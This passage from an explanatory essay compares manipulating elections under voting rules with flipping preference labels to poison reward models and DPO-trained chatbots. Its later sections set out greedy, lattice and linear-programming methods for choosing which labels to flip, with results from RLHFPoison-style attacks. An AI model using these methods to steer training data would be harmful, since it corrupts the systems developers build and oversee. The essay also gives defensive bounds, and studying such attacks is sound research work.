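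Finding a manipulation is also easy for a coalition when there are few candidates and all votes count equally, because it doesn't matter which member casts which ballot. Ten members ranking three candidates have only 3,003 distinct combinations of ballots. If their votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do, it matters who casts which ballot, so the number of combinations rises to about 60 million, and each new member multiplies it by six.

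Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang showed that weighting the votes can make finding a manipulation NP-hard with as few as three candidates. Under the veto rule, for example, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose that other shareholders with a total weight of 21 have vetoed p, and nobody has vetoed b or c. Four shareholders with weights of 6, 10, 12 and 16 want p to win, so they need to put more than 21 on b and more than 21 on c. Their weights are all even and add up to 44, so they have to split them exactly in half, which they can do because 6 + 16 and 10 + 12 both make 22. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard in general but, as with the gift card, easy when the numbers are small.

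It is often easier to work out how to stop a candidate from winning than how to make one win. Under Borda and veto, even a weighted coalition can quickly determine whether it can stop a given candidate. Under STV, this problem is also NP-hard with three or more candidates.

The table shows the complexity of making a chosen candidate win when the manipulators know all the other votes.

| Rule | Who manipulates | Number of candidates | Complexity |
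|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule with a fast count | One voter | Few | Fast: try every ballot |
| Plurality | One voter or a coalition | Any | Fast |
| Borda, Copeland, maximin | One voter | Any | Fast: greedy method |
| Second-order Copeland | One voter | Unlimited | NP-hard |
| STV | One voter | Unlimited | NP-hard |
| Ranked pairs | One voter | Unlimited | NP-hard |
| Borda, maximin | Coalition of two | Unlimited | NP-hard |
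| Majority | Weighted coalition | Two | Fast: vote for the one you want |
| Veto, Borda, STV | Weighted coalition | Three or more | NP-hard |

A chatbot can write far more than five different answers, so a rater can't rely on having few candidates. If she instead considered every way to label her batch, she would have to predict what the developer's training would produce from each one. Ten comparisons can be labeled in 1,024 ways, but for 500 comparisons the number of ways has 151 digits.

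### What hardness protects and what it assumes

Bartholdi and colleagues hoped to protect elections even from a voter with free and perfect information, by making that information too hard to use. They would have preferred a rule that was as dependably hard to manipulate as a good cipher is to break, but complexity theory offered no way to prove that. They accepted that only a few elections might be hard to manipulate, that real ones might be too small for the difficulty to matter, and that shortcuts might work well despite NP-hardness. They also pointed out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness.

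Later work supports some of these doubts. Betzler and colleagues judged the elections constructed in their own proof unrealistic, because the points have to fit with no slack across many candidates. They concluded that the hardness of Borda has little bearing on whether people could manipulate it in practice. In Walsh's experiments with STV and veto, almost every election was computationally easy.

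The proofs also assume that the manipulators need exact success. The Borda result, for example, concerns whether two voters are enough. Davies and colleagues describe a simple alternative in which coalition members take turns using the greedy method until their candidate wins. This never requires more than one voter beyond the minimum. In the example with x, y and z, it takes three voters instead of two. A coalition that can recruit one more member therefore has no hard problem to solve. A rater who only wants to shift a chatbot's behavior slightly needs even less precision.

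Assuming that a manipulator has full information can make manipulation look easier than it is. Bartholdi and colleagues made this assumption to be cautious, since a manipulator who knows less should find her task no easier. Missing information can even make an easy problem hard. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) showed that, under weak assumptions, if a rule is hard for a fully informed weighted coalition to manipulate, it is also hard for a single ordinary voter who is unsure how others will vote. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) found that incomplete information makes manipulation intractable under many common rules. The greedy method needs every candidate's total to fill even second place on the ballot, so it is of little use to a rater who sees only her own labels.

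## Evidence that manipulation is usually easy to compute

If a voting rule is NP-hard to manipulate, every known method for finding a manipulation is slow on some elections. But a voter only has to manipulate the election she is voting in. Since about 2006, theorists have found that fast methods work on most of the elections they have studied.

In this literature, a manipulation problem is easy if a computer can quickly find a lie that works or establish that none exists. Suppose a million people have voted and the leader is 40,000 votes ahead. One more voter can tell at once that no ballot of hers will change the result, so her problem is easy even though she can't manipulate the election. Whether manipulation is easy to compute is therefore a separate question from whether it is often possible, and much of the evidence that it is easy comes from elections in which it is rarely possible.

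### A search that works for any rule

*Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives a simple algorithm for a coalition that knows all the other ballots. The coalition first fills in its ballots arbitrarily and counts the votes to find the winner, a. Then, for each other candidate c, it has every member rank c first and a last, and counts again. It stops as soon as someone other than a wins. With 100 candidates, this takes at most 100 counts.

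The algorithm finds every candidate the coalition could elect if there are exactly two such candidates and the election is weakly monotone. Weakly monotone means that if c can win at all, a does not win when every coalition member ranks c first and a last. When the algorithm tries the second electable candidate, a can't win, so the second candidate must win.

So if 90% of the elections a coalition can influence meet both conditions, no voting rule can make more than 10% of them hard to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm expect most elections to meet the conditions, because ranking a candidate higher should normally help her, and candidates' scores tend to spread out in a large electorate. A small coalition will occasionally be able to choose between the two leaders, but it will rarely be able to make a third candidate win. Conitzer and Sandholm's simulations of common voting rules supported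 this. A designer could get around the result by counting a ballot only if it contained the solution to a hard factoring problem, but they don't consider that a satisfactory voting rule.

The four shareholders in the previous section, who wanted p to win under the veto rule, show how the algorithm can fail. They could elect any of three candidates. All vetoing c would elect b, all vetoing b would elect c, and splitting their vetoes exactly in half between b and c would elect p. After its arbitrary first try, the algorithm has all members put the same candidates first and last, so it would find the split only if the first try happened to produce it.

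### Averages that concentrate on hard elections

A method can have a good average record because most of the elections in the average are trivial. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to prevent this by drawing elections from what they call a junta distribution, which concentrates on the difficult ones. For coalitions, it has five properties:

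- finding a manipulation is still NP-hard for the elections that the distribution can produce;
- manipulation is possible in a fair share of them and impossible in a fair share, so always guessing the same answer would often be wrong;
- no election has a probability that is positive but negligible, so the hard ones can't be present in name only;
- the distribution treats all the rival candidates alike;
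- it leaves out elections that the coalition could win by casting identical ballots.

They then tested a greedy method on coalitions whose votes carry different weights. The members fill in their ballots in turn, each ranking the coalition's favourite first and the other candidates from the lowest current score to the highest. For Borda, veto and similar scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates, they proved that the method usually gives the right answer on a junta distribution, and that its failure rate falls towards zero as the problem grows. The method fails on elections where the coalition must divide into blocks in one very specific way, and such elections are rare.

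Procaccia and Rosenschein admit that their choice of properties is open to argument. They hoped that a method that succeeds on a junta distribution would also succeed on most other reasonable distributions. They showed that their own method succeeds when votes are uniformly random, but they did not prove the general claim.

### How often a random lie works

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) studies how often voters have an opportunity to manipulate. It assumes impartial culture, meaning that every voter's true ranking is uniformly random. It then calculates the chance that a voter who replaces her ballot with another random ranking prefers the new result.

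Their bound depends on ε, the distance between the voting rule and the nearest rule that is either a dictatorship or one under which at most two candidates can ever win. A rule has distance 0.1 from a dictatorship if turning it into one would require changing the winner in 10% of all possible elections. With three candidates and a neutral rule (one that treats all candidates alike), a randomly chosen voter succeeds in manipulating the election with probability at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters.

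With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, so nobody needs a theorem to know that the search is easy. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to neutral rules with four or more candidates. In their version, a random voter picks four candidates who are next to each other on her ballot and shuffles them. If the rule is at least ε away from a dictatorship and there are m candidates, then, as Friedgut and colleagues report the theorem:

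probability of success ≥ ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴)

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the requirement that the rule be neutral. Many real procedures are not neutral. For example, a search engine in child-safe mode can't rank an adult page first however relevant it is, and a dead man on a 2010 ballot for the New York State Senate could not have taken office however many votes he received. The paper's bound is lower still, with n raised to the power of 67.

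These bounds are polynomial, so the chance of success does not fall exponentially as the election grows. Theorists care about this because it rules out one way a voting rule could have been safe. But the bounds don't guarantee a voter a realistic chance. With a million voters and four candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel's bound is about 3 in 10⁵⁴, even if ε is 1, its largest possible value.

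The true probability may be far higher, since Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. But some rules also have an upper limit. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with n voters, a single voter can manipulate at most a fraction of elections on the order of 1/√n. For a million voters, that is about one in a thousand.

A voter can easily find a shuffle of this kind when one would work. A ballot with 100 candidates has 97 runs of four neighbours, and each run has 24 possible orders, so she has at most 2,328 ballots to test. However, most elections aren't close enough for any of these ballots to make a difference.

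### Recruiting one more member

All these theorems depend on assumptions about how people vote. Approximation algorithms avoid such assumptions by seeking an approximate solution instead of an exact one. A large enough coalition can elect almost anyone under almost any rule, so computational hardness matters only when members are scarce.

Under Borda, as the previous section mentioned, members who take turns using the greedy method need at most one more voter than the smallest coalition that could succeed. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this. Conitzer and Walsh describe the proof as long and intricate, but the earlier example, in which a coalition wanted to elect d against x, y and z, shows why the method works:

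| | d | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coalition votes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After d > x > y > z | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After d > x > y > z | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| After d > z > y > x | **9** | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Among d's rivals, each ballot gives the most points to whichever has the fewest, which keeps their scores close together. The rivals gain an average of one point each per ballot, while d gains three.

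Xia and colleagues later adapted a scheduling algorithm to cover every rule that awards points by ballot position. The algorithm may need up to m − 2 extra coalition members, where m is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, that is up to eight extra people, which would hardly matter to a coalition of 1,000 but would be a serious problem for a coalition of two.

### Walsh's experiments

A theorem about elections that grow without limit may not describe an election with 50 voters. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, therefore generated three-candidate elections with randomly weighted votes under the veto rule and measured how long it took to determine whether each could be manipulated. In these elections, finding a manipulation amounts to dividing the coalition's weights into two suitable groups, so he could use an efficient algorithm for that problem.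 He tested 10,000 elections for each combination of settings.

Walsh looked for a pattern common in NP-hard problems. In satisfiability, for example, a random problem with few clauses almost always has a solution and one with many clauses almost never does. The switch is abrupt, and the hardest problems cluster around it. Walsh found nothing like this for the veto rule. As the coalition grew, its chance of success rose smoothly, and the curve did not become steeper in larger elections. The algorithm solved every problem after exploring only a few branches, even when the coalition had a moderate chance of success.

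Walsh's explanation is that the exact division of the weights rarely matters. If the coalition's favourite has no more vetoes than one of her two rivals, all the members should veto the other rival. If she has more than both, the coalition has to split its vetoes, but usually either a rough split will do or the coalition is too weak for any split to work. A precise split is necessary only if the coalition has almost exactly enough weight. He estimates, with an argument he calls heuristic, that the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the coalition grows.

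He could produce hard elections by arranging that kind of balance. In his "hung" elections, all the other voters veto the coalition's favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight, so it can win only by dividing its vetoes exactly in half. The search then took much longer, and elections switched abruptly from ones the coalition could win to ones it couldn't. But if just one other voter, with about the same weight as a coalition member, cast a random veto, the problem became easy again.

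Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, studied STV, which is NP-hard to manipulate even for one voter. The elections had up to 128 voters and 128 candidates, with 1,000 elections for each combination of the two numbers. Votes were uniformly random in some elections and correlated in others, so that, for example, the second voter had a 50% chance of copying the first. Walsh also drew real votes from a faculty hiring committee and from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft.

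In the largest elections with random votes, Walsh's algorithm took an average of about three minutes on a desktop computer to find a manipulation or prove that none existed. The method by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang from the previous section took almost two hours. In the worst case, that method's search grows by a factor of 1.62 per candidate, which is a factor of more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. When Walsh kept the number of voters fixed, his algorithm's search grew by a factor of only about 1.008 per candidate.

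Searches did get longer when the numbers of voters and candidates rose together. The average was about 960 steps with 64 of each and about 159,000 with 128 of each. But in elections that large, a single voter could rarely change the result, so most of these long searches must have ended in a proof that manipulation was impossible. Walsh found that one voter had a significant chance of changing the result only when there were few voters and few candidates.

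The spacecraft data in Walsh's experiments contained only ten ballots, so he had to draw the same ballots repeatedly to simulate larger electorates. When he tested coalitions under STV, all members cast the same ballot. Some coalitions can succeed only by dividing their votes, so this test doesn't settle whether coalition manipulation is hard in practice, which he had called an open question in an earlier paper, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009).

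### The square-root threshold

The size of coalition needed to change an election's result depends on how close elections usually are. In the simplest case, there are two candidates and the coalition's members just vote for the one they want. If a million other people vote by tossing a coin, the lead has a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes. A coalition of 100 turns a defeat into a victory in about 4% of elections, because the lead is rarely that small. A coalition of 1,000 does so in about 34%, and one of 10,000 wins practically every time.

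With three or more candidates, the members may have to lie, but the scale is the same. In Walsh's veto experiments, the coalition's chance of electing its candidate closely followed the formula 1 − ⅔e^(−k/√n), where k is the number of members and n the number of other voters. If the formula holds for a million voters, it gives the figures in the last column:

| Coalition members | Chance of winning, two candidates, coin-toss votes | Chance of winning, veto rule, by Walsh's formula |
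|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 54% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that almost all common voting rules have a threshold of this kind. If the coalition grows more slowly than n^p for some p below ½, the chance that it can change the result falls towards zero. If it grows faster than n^p for some p above ½, the chance that it can elect any candidate it likes approaches one, and a simple greedy procedure finds the ballots it needs to cast. The theorem requires votes to be independent draws from one distribution in which every ranking is possible. The result for faster-growing coalitions also requires all rankings to be equally likely.

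This left open the case of coalitions close to the square root in size. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that for a coalition of c√n members, the chance of success rises smoothly from zero to one as c increases. They take this as a sign that the problem is easy in practice even at the critical size, because hard problems often have abrupt transitions and easy problems often have smooth ones. But researchers have only observed this pattern in other problems, and the theorem doesn't establish how long the computation takes.

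Mossel and colleagues assume a fixed number of candidates, each of whom has a real chance of winning. This excludes most lopsided elections. If each of a million voters independently prefers one candidate with probability 51%, her expected lead is 20,000 votes, and a coalition of 1,000 on the other side has essentially no chance. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, n, so the coalition has to grow in proportion to n rather than √n. This is also true when voters influence each other or respond to the same news, because opinion can then shift by several percentage points at once. Raters who follow the same written guidelines may agree by much wider margins.

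### What hardness may still be worth

Conitzer and Sandholm call computational hardness "a leaky barrier" if fast algorithms often succeed, but add that it is presumably better than nothing. Friedgut and colleagues also thought the theorems left some hope, for three reasons. First, real votes are not uniformly random, and no such theorem could cover every distribution of votes, because one can always choose a distribution that contains only elections nobody can manipulate. Second, the successes may come from a small minority of voters, while most people could not find a manipulation efficiently or have none to find. Third, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel's theorem applied only to neutral rules, but Mossel and Rácz have since removed that restriction.

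Walsh (2010), in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?*, gives two reasons to be cautious about the theorems, although his own experiments also suggest that manipulation is usually easy to compute. The theorems usually assume simple distributions such as uniform votes, while real votes are correlated. They also describe what happens in the limit, but not how large the constants are.

Mossel and colleagues give an explicit value of c for which a coalition of c√n members is guaranteed at least a given chance of electing any candidate it chooses, but this value can be very large. For a 90% chance with three candidates and uniformly random votes, their formula gives c ≈ 386, or 386,000 members in an electorate of a million. With four candidates, the formula gives about 2.1 million members, more than the whole electorate. Smaller coalitions probably do just as well, as Walsh's curve suggests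 for the veto rule, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Correlation can make manipulation harder to compute, as in the hung elections, but it can also make it easier. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction along a line, as in the earlier case of tax rates. Conitzer and Walsh report that limiting voters to such preferences often makes manipulation easier to compute, though not always. One reason is that far fewer ballots are possible. Only 512 of the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten candidates fit a given line.

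If the shareholders must also cast ballots that fit the line, the restriction removes their problem. With three candidates, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, so the middle candidate gets no vetoes under the veto rule. If p is in the middle, p can lose only on a tie-break. If b or c is in the middle, that candidate has no vetoes while p already has 21, so p can't win. Either way, the shareholders don't have to split their weights, which was the NP-hard part of the problem.

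Mossel and colleagues show that their results on the square-root threshold still hold under this restriction, with different constants, if voters are spread uniformly along a line and the candidates are evenly spaced. Such an electorate doesn't need computational hardness to prevent manipulation, though, because choosing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked.

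Easy computation also helps the people who run an election. Mossel and colleagues point out that the calculations a coalition would use are closely related to finding the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result. Auditors need that number to decide how thoroughly to check a count, so a rule that made it hard to compute would hinder auditors as well as manipulators.

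## Computing which labels to change in a reward model's training data

An attacker trying to steer a reward model has to find a set of label flips that makes training produce the model he has in mind, much as a manipulator in an election looks for a ballot that elects her candidate. If flips are hard to make, he wants the smallest such set. He can test a set by retraining the model, but that takes far longer than counting votes. Yang and colleagues show that, for a simple kind of model, he can work out the effect of a flip without retraining.

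### Every flip has a fixed effect

Their model is log-linear DPO. An answer's score is again a weighted sum of fixed features, and the policy gives the answer a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Training adjusts only the weights, with a small penalty for moving them far from their starting values.

In the nuclear example, the careful answer was two points ahead, so the slope was 0.12 for the honest label and 0.88 in the opposite direction for the flipped one. Flipping the label therefore changed the slope by 0.12 + 0.88 = 1. The change is 1 whatever the lead, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. For example, the two figures would have been 0.50 and 0.50 if the answers had been level, and 0.05 and 0.95 if the careful answer had led by three points.

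So the change doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. Each flip shifts the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, by the same vector at every stage of training:

shift from one flip = τ × (features of the answer labelled better − features of the other answer)

Here τ is the same coefficient that sets the strength of the drift penalty in RLHF.

Training ends where the gradient of the loss is zero. At the weights the attacker wants, the unaltered data give a nonzero gradient, g. Flipping a label shifts this gradient, so if he can find flips whose shifts add up to −g, the gradient there becomes zero. The loss in this model is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so training must then end at those weights. He can therefore check a candidate set of flips by adding vectors instead of retraining the model.

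### Hitting the target and nearly hitting it

With a single feature, each shift is a number. Suppose flipping four comparisons would shift the gradient by 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the attacker needs a total of 12. Of the 16 possible sets of flips, only 5 and 7 together give exactly 12. If he always takes the largest shift that still fits, he takes 8 and then 3, which makes 11 and leaves him 1 short.

A total shift of 11 instead of 12 is good enough for most purposes. If the slope changes by 20 for each unit of weight, a total shift of 12 moves the weight by 0.6, and a total of 11 moves it by 0.55. An attacker who wanted the chatbot to be friendlier towards nuclear power would hardly notice the difference. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if the shifts miss their target by a distance ε, the final weights miss theirs by at most ε/m, where m is a lower limit on how sharply the bowl curves.

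Deciding whether any set of flips hits the target is NP-hard in general, according to Yang and colleagues, and so is deciding whether any set comes within a given distance of it. With one feature and no room for error, this is the gift card problem, which a table of reachable totals solves easily if the numbers are round. With hundreds of features, the table no longer helps, because almost every set of flips produces a different combination of totals and the table becomes nearly as long as the list of sets.

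### A lattice method and a greedy method

Yang and colleagues offer two ways to search for which labels to flip. The first temporarily lets the attacker use each flip any whole number of times, including negative numbers. The totals the attacker can reach then form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and mathematicians have had fast methods for finding a lattice point near a given target since the 1980s.

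Many grid points don't correspond to possible attacks. For example, using the shift of 3 four times also gives 12, but an attacker can flip each label only once. The method therefore adds a penalty of M² times the sum of the squared uses. Using one flip four times adds 16M², while using 5 and 7 once each adds only 2M², so the possible attack scores better. If the penalty is too high, the method flips too few labels. Once M² exceeds 16 in this example, flipping only the 8, which misses the target by 4, scores better than flipping the 5 and 7, which hits it exactly. Yang and colleagues prove that no single value of M works for every problem.

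The method's standard worst-case guarantee is also weak. For 50 comparisons, it allows the returned grid point to be about 240 million times as far from the target as the nearest one. The method usually does much better, but its preparation requires a lot of computation as the number of comparisons grows, so Yang and colleagues use it only on small problems.

The greedy method is simpler and can handle more data. At each step, it picks the flip whose shift points most directly toward the target, regardless of the shift's length. It then subtracts that shift from the change still needed and repeats with the remainder. It stops when the remainder is small enough or when it has used K flips, the attacker's limit.

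The greedy method can go wrong when several comparisons have similar effects, because it may choose one in place of another. Yang and colleagues measure this with the coherence, μ, which depends on the two shifts that lie most nearly along the same line. It is 0 if all the shifts are at right angles to each other and 1 if two of them lie along one line. If an exact attack with K flips exists and all shifts have the same length, the greedy method is certain to find it when

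μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

The guarantee covers seven flips only if the coherence μ is below 0.077, and the condition is stricter when the shifts have unequal lengths. In a random sample of 401 real comparisons, μ was 0.807, so the guarantee covered only one flip. Even in a sample that Yang and colleagues chose for its low coherence, μ was 0.263, so the guarantee covered only two.

The guarantee is much more conservative than necessary. On artificial data, the guarantee covered three flips, but the greedy method still found most of the correct flips well beyond that number, and its accuracy declined gradually.

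### When no attack with K flips can succeed

The same geometry can help a developer, because a limited number of flips can shift the gradient only so far. If every shift has length 1, then K flips can't shift it further than

√(K + μK(K − 1))

Ten flips whose shifts are at right angles to each other reach a distance of at most 3.2. The limit is 5.8 at the selected sample's coherence of 0.263, and 9.1 at a coherence of 0.807. If the target is further away than the limit, even after allowing for a near miss, no method can find an attack with ten flips. A second test by Yang and colleagues replaces the coherence with the spectral norm, which measures how strongly the shifts can reinforce each other as a group.

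A dataset full of near-duplicates is therefore easier to attack than a varied one of the same size. The tests can rule out an attack but can't confirm that one exists, because a target within the limit may still be unreachable. In the example with four comparisons, the largest shift from a single flip is 8, so one flip can't reach 12. The same formula gives a limit of 16 for two flips, but there may be no two flips that add up to 12. The developer also has to know which target to test for.

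### Tests on human comparisons

Yang and colleagues tried both methods on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each answer into 768 features. Only one test compared the methods directly, and in it the attack flipped seven of 50 comparisons. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven out of 50. Both methods found the right seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds.

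The speed is less impressive because Yang and colleagues chose a target that they knew could be reached. They picked seven comparisons at random, added up their shifts and gave the methods the total as the target. An actual attacker would start from the behaviour he wanted, without knowing whether any set of flips would produce it.

The test also covers only an easy case of the problem. With 768 features and 50 comparisons, there are many more equations than unknowns. Unless some of the shifts are combinations of others, which is unlikely with only 50, the equations have only one solution, and the standard method for solving simultaneous equations would find it. The problem is hard when there are many more comparisons than features, because the equations then have infinitely many fractional solutions and the attacker has to find one made of whole flips.

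After retraining, the attacked policy was a distance of 0.224 from the honest one, while the attacked policies were about 0.012 from their targets. But in other runs on the same dataset, the distance to the target hardly changed even when the lattice method missed many of the right flips because its penalty was too high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, on which different flips can lead to similar policies. This suggests that an attacker can make mistakes and still get close to the target policy. It also means that a small distance to the target is weak evidence that the method found the right flips.

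*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the greedy method on a much larger problem, to create a poisoned dataset for testing defences. The attack aims for a policy opposed to the honest one, or a point partway there if the budget runs out. It flips 48,000 labels and ends with a relative gap of about 9% between the required and achieved shifts, which is close enough to move the trained policy substantially. The search is evidently manageable at that size, though no rater controls 48,000 labels.

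### Fractional flips and the linear program

The search is much easier if the attacker can partly flip a label. Kusaka and colleagues assume he can set the probability that a comparison's label favours one answer to any value between 0 and 1. This is roughly realistic when many people label the same pair, since he can flip only some of their labels. They also assume that the features are fixed and that the developer finds the best possible fit.

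The best fit depends on the labels only through one total per feature, added up over the answers that the labels favour. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model. So if the attacker already has one attack that works, he can look for a cheaper one with the same totals. Let p be the list of original label probabilities, q the list under the attack that works, and z the changes he will actually make. Let Φ be a table with one column per comparison, which holds the differences between the two answers' features. His problem is then:

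minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N|

subject to Φz = Φ(q − p), and 0 ≤ pᵢ + zᵢ ≤ 1 for every comparison i

This is a linear program, because the conditions are linear and splitting each change into an increase and a decrease makes the cost linear too. Other measures of cost give a convex program, in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Standard software solves both kinds of program efficiently.

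In the example with shifts of 3, 5, 7 and 8, the fractional attack with the fewest flips uses all of the 8 and four sevenths of the 7. This adds up to 12 and takes 1.57 flips instead of two. If each pair has only one label, the attacker has to round, which gives a total of either 8 or 15. Both are further from 12 than the 11 he got by taking the largest shift that fits. But if seven people have labelled the pair with the shift of 7, he can flip four of their labels and reach exactly 12.

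Rounding usually affects only a limited part of the data. If every original label is 0 or 1, a standard result on linear programs implies that some optimal solution has no more fractional flips than the model has features. With 160,000 comparisons and 3,000 features, at most 3,000 of the 160,000 labels would need rounding.

Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost without solving the program. They split the planned change, q − p, into a part that has no effect on the feature totals and a part, e, that accounts for the whole effect. Provided that adding e to the original labels keeps every probability between 0 and 1,

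(sum of eᵢ²) / (largest |eᵢ|) ≤ minimum cost ≤ sum of |eᵢ|

If e would take some probabilities out of that range, the upper bound uses a blend of e and the original attack. This bound is never higher than the original cost. In the example, the bounds are 1.5 and 1.88, and the true value is 1.57. On artificial data, the sum on the right was a good upper estimate even where the theorem didn't guarantee it, and was about three to four times the lower bound.

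### Why more features raise the cost

Each feature adds a total that the attacker has to match. Suppose the model in the example also has a feature for length. Flipping the 5 raises the length total by 1, flipping the 7 lowers it by 1, and the other two flips don't change it. Flipping both the 5 and the 7 still has the right effect on both features, but the attack that used fewer flips no longer works, because flipping four sevenths of the 7 would also change how the model treats length. The attack with the fewest flips now uses all of the 8 and a third each of the 5 and the 7, for a total of 1.67 flips.

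Kusaka and colleagues prove that if one set of features can express everything that another can, and both can express the attacker's target, the attacker must flip at least as many labels with the richer set. A reward model with a more detailed representation of text should therefore be harder to steer towards a given target by flipping labels, as long as training leaves that representation unchanged.

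### When training also changes the features

Developers often train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights, and the shift from a flip depends on the current state of the model. An attacker could still calculate the shift from each flip at his target and choose flips that make the gradient zero there. But the loss may have many low points, so a zero gradient at the target no longer guarantees that training will end there. Yang and colleagues point out that their closeness guarantee fails for the same reason. Even with a linear reward model, where each flip has a fixed effect, the developer still has to train a policy on the rewards, and a small error in the rewards may cause a large error in behaviour.

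A related problem is that several reward models may fit the altered labels equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on the starting values and the learning algorithm. Kusaka and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the target model is among the best fits, whether or not training finds it.

Under this looser definition, the number of labels the attacker must change can fall sharply. If the network is flexible enough to merge all its features into one, the attacker has to match a single total instead of thousands. This gives the developer a minimum number of label changes below which no attack can work, but Kusaka and colleagues consider it too pessimistic as an estimate because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such features.

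The attacker also can no longer avoid retraining. To judge a set of flips exactly, he has to know what model those labels would produce, so every step of his search involves solving a training problem. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) covers the same difficulty in ordinary classifiers, where the exact objective depends on the entire future course of training. Its attack therefore optimizes only the next step. In each round, it flips a limited share of the labels in the current batch so that the next update moves the model towards the target, or away from where honest labels would lead. This attacker sits between the data and the server and sees the model as it changes, whereas a rater has usually submitted her labels before training starts.

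### Fewer flips in actual training

An attacker can also ignore these difficulties and hope the approximation is good enough. Kusaka and colleagues tested this by solving the linear program with the network's features from before training, then training the whole network with DPO. They began with RLHFPoison, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues that makes a chatbot's answers longer. RLHFPoison flipped 5% of the labels, and they then used the linear program to look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect.

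| Dataset | Model | Flips saved | Increase in length, original attack | Increase in length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

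The largest reduction in label flips was on HH-RLHF with Phi-3.5-mini, from about 8,000 to about 5,600. But this halved the attack's effect, and the attacker might have done as well by leaving out some of the original flips. With the two Llama models on the same dataset, the attack lost less of its effect, and the losses were within the margin of error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack with fewer flips was roughly as effective as the original or more so, but the reduction in flips was much smaller.

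Within each dataset, the saving shrinks as the number of features rises from 3,072 in Phi-3.5-mini to 5,120 in Llama-2-13b, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, every model had more features than there were training comparisons, and the program saved nothing. With artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. A larger dataset gives the attacker more ways to produce the same totals, but it also contains more honest labels to outweigh.

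### How far the parallel with voting goes

Choosing which labels to flip is hard mainly when the result must be exact, as with coalitions manipulating a Borda count. A greedy method or a rounded linear program often comes close to the exact result.

An inexact result is much more useful to someone attacking a reward model than to someone manipulating a veto election. The four shareholders who wanted p to win under the veto rule had to divide their weights into 22 and 22, and dividing them into 18 and 26 would have elected b. The attacker who reached 11 instead of 12 still got more than nine tenths of what he wanted.

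A rater without an exact target may want to push the model as far as possible in one direction by flipping ten labels. She can rank her comparisons by how far each flip would move the model that way and flip the top ten. When the features are fixed and the overall change is small, this is close to the best she can do, and it requires only sorting. She would still have to know how far each flip would move the model, or have some cruder way to guess.

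In other respects, voting is easier to manipulate. The counting rule is public and quick to apply, and the same ballots always give the same result, apart from ties. A training run is slow and expensive, and its outcome is partly random. There is also more evidence on voting. Walsh measured how hard the manipulation problem was in many thousands of elections, including ones that nobody could manipulate. Yang and colleagues hide a solution in each test problem, and Kusaka and colleagues start from an existing attack, so neither study measures how often an attacker could reach a target of his own choosing.

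NP-hardness usually makes little difference to a single rater, because she has to settle for an approximation anyway. Suppose she labels 500 pairs for a model with 3,072 fixed features. Her 500 labels would have to match 3,072 totals, one for each feature, so she can't hit most targets exactly, however long she computes.

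## What a rater would need to know and what is hidden

The attacks in the previous section assume that the attacker can see every comparison, its label and the features of both answers. A rater has a prompt, two answers and a button to press. She doesn't know:

- how other raters label, and so whether the model already leans her way or has a long way to go;
- which pairs are still to come, so she can't save her lies for the comparisons where they would do most;
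- which features the model will extract, and so what else her labels will reward;
- the settings of the training run, such as τ, which can decide whether a lie helps her at all;
- what else goes into the chatbot, such as labels from a language model or separate rewards for other qualities, which may swamp or cancel her influence.

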